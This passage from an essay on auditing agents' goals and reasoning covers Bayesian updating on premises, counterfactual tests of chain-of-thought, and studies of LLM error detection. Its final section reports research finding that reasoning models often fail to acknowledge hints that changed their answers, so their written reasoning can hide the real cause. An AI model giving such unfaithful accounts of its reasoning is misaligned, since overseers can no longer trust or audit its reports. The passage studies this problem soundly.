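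If an auditor later gets the chance to check one premise, she also learns about the other. In the original example, the probability that the goal is sound was 0.81 after the bad subgoal. If she then finds that the belief is sound, that probability falls to 0.054/(0.054 + 0.048), or about 0.53, because the belief can no longer explain the bad subgoal. If she finds that the belief is unsound, the probability returns to 0.9.

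If she can check neither, she can compare several subgoals that rest on the same goal but on different beliefs. Suppose each belief is sound with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and every subgoal turns out bad. The probability that the shared goal is sound falls from 0.9 to 0.81 after one bad subgoal, 0.67 after two, 0.49 after three and 0.31 after four, because each further failure makes it less likely that a different mistaken belief explains each one.

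*The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001) argues that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution, and proposes a different Bayesian solution. The philosopher Deborah Mayo denies that the Bayesian approach solves the problem. She thinks scientists often do solve it, by testing the background assumptions separately from the main hypothesis.

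If the auditor couldn't check the premises, she needs some other basis for the 0.9 and 0.6. She might have the agent's track record, for instance if four in ten of its past beliefs about trains turned out to be badly founded. Without such evidence, she should at least try other starting probabilities and see whether her verdict changes.

### Changing one thing and watching the subgoal

An auditor who can't check a premise separately may still be able to change it. If the credulous smoker has stated his real reasons for wanting to smoke, we can expect him to lose the desire once he is convinced that smoking is harmful. We can also expect him to lose it if his health is no longer at stake, say because a doctor has given him a hypothetical injection that guarantees good health whatever he does.

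If we show the smoker the medical evidence and he accepts it but still lights up, health was probably not his only reason, and he may simply like smoking. If he says the evidence is forged, we haven't changed his belief, so we still don't know whether his desire depends on it. But we have learned that his belief is unlikely to be well founded, since no evidence seems able to change it.

The auditor can also compare amounts. A woman says that an end is worth 100 to her, that a certain means has a 0.9 chance of achieving it, and that she has no other way to achieve it. She should be willing to pay up to 90 for the means, but she will pay no more than 30, so she can't be acting on both stated figures. Her real credence may be 0.3, or the end may be worth only about 33 to her.

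To decide between these explanations, we need a test that doesn't use the doubtful credence. We could offer to bring about the end ourselves if a fair coin lands heads. If she would pay up to 50 for that, the end really is worth 100 to her and her credence in the original means must be 0.3. If she would pay only about 17, she overstated the value of the end. (This assumes that she maximises expected utility and values the end equally however it comes about.)

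Researchers test language models in similar ways, usually by examining the "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factors presented as decisive in that reasoning and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. For example, if a model recommends the 8.10 train and its stated reason is that the user has to arrive by ten, we could move the appointment to the afternoon and see whether the model recommends a later train.

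*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes a stricter test, under which a statement in the reasoning is irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. This seems too strict for derivations with more than one support. If the woman learns that the council is *not* meeting, she will still set her alarm for 6.30 because of the dog, but the meeting was a good reason to set it. To find out whether the meeting mattered to her, we would have to remove the dog as a reason and then see whether cancelling the meeting made a difference.

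A failed test therefore raises the Duhem–Quine problem again. If the subgoal doesn't change when it should, the agent may not have believed the new evidence, may have had a reason it didn't mention, or may have failed to work out what the change implied.

Passing the tests doesn't show that the premises are sound either. The credulous smoker might pass them all, and so might the Tuesday man, who would rebook his operation if the surgeon moved the agony to a Wednesday. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed agent would also pass them all, so no test of this kind can rule it out.

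### Faulty steps and sound steps on faulty premises

When the agent writes its reasoning down, an auditor can check it step by step. Suppose a pupil has to work out how many eggs are left when someone buys three boxes of twelve and uses six. She writes 3 × 12 = 38, then 38 − 6 = 32. Her mistake is in the multiplication. The subtraction is correct, but it gives the wrong answer because it starts from 38.

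*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls a step like the subtraction an "accumulation error" and tests whether language models can distinguish such steps from steps that are wrong in themselves.

They had a small language model solve maths problems, then chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. They also had a larger model plant errors in some of the right ones. A third model labelled each step and its premises, and two of the researchers checked 71 of the labelled solutions by hand. The two disagreed with the premise labels in 4 solutions and with the error labels in 5.

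In the ordinary approach, a model reads the whole solution up to a given step and classifies that step. In the new approach, the model first identifies the step's premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to check it. It then checks the arithmetic using the step alone, and the logic using only the step and its premises. Finally, the procedure follows the links between steps and marks any correct step that depends on an incorrect one. This is close to Doyle's method, since the links record immediate premises rather than ultimate assumptions.

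For Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models they tested, these were the percentages of steps it classified correctly in wrong solutions to primary school problems:

| Kind of step | Whole solution | Premises only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8 | 88.8 |
| Wrong in itself | 60.9 | 75.3 |
| Sound, but on faulty premises | 12.0 | 57.5 |

GPT-4o improved from 13.2 to 44.9 per cent on the sound steps with faulty premises, presumably in part because it no longer had to recognise these steps as a separate kind. It only had to judge each step and its premises, and the links between them were then used to identify the sound steps that relied on faulty premises. But with the new method the models also wrongly rejected more correct steps, and they still missed many errors. They are older models, so the percentages matter less than the comparison between the two methods.

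The planted errors were much easier to find than the natural ones. With the new method, GPT-4o averaged 86.7 per cent on primary school solutions with planted errors and 65.2 per cent on solutions that were wrong to begin with. Anyone who tests an auditor by planting mistakes may therefore overestimate how many real ones the auditor will catch.

Maths problems also leave out the hardest part of auditing a subgoal, since nobody has to ask whether the three boxes of eggs were worth buying, and every step has an answer we can check. With the smoker or the Tuesday man, the same method could show that the steps after the first premise were sound, but somebody would still have to judge that premise.

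### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

The method also assumes that the written reasoning is how the agent reached its conclusion. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that a perfectly consistent chain of reasoning may be an explanation made up afterwards. The man with the smoke alarm could likewise explain his purchase using only true statements from the fire brigade's leaflet, and every step would follow, even though he bought the alarm because of his horoscope.

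Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints such as an appeal to the user's opinion. He then measured how often a model's written reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for one model to 89.9 per cent for another.

These figures depend partly on what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young classified the reasoning in the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall acknowledgement rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. But even the best model did not mention the hint in about a tenth of the cases where the hint had changed its answer. In those cases, an auditor could check every stated premise and step without finding the hint.
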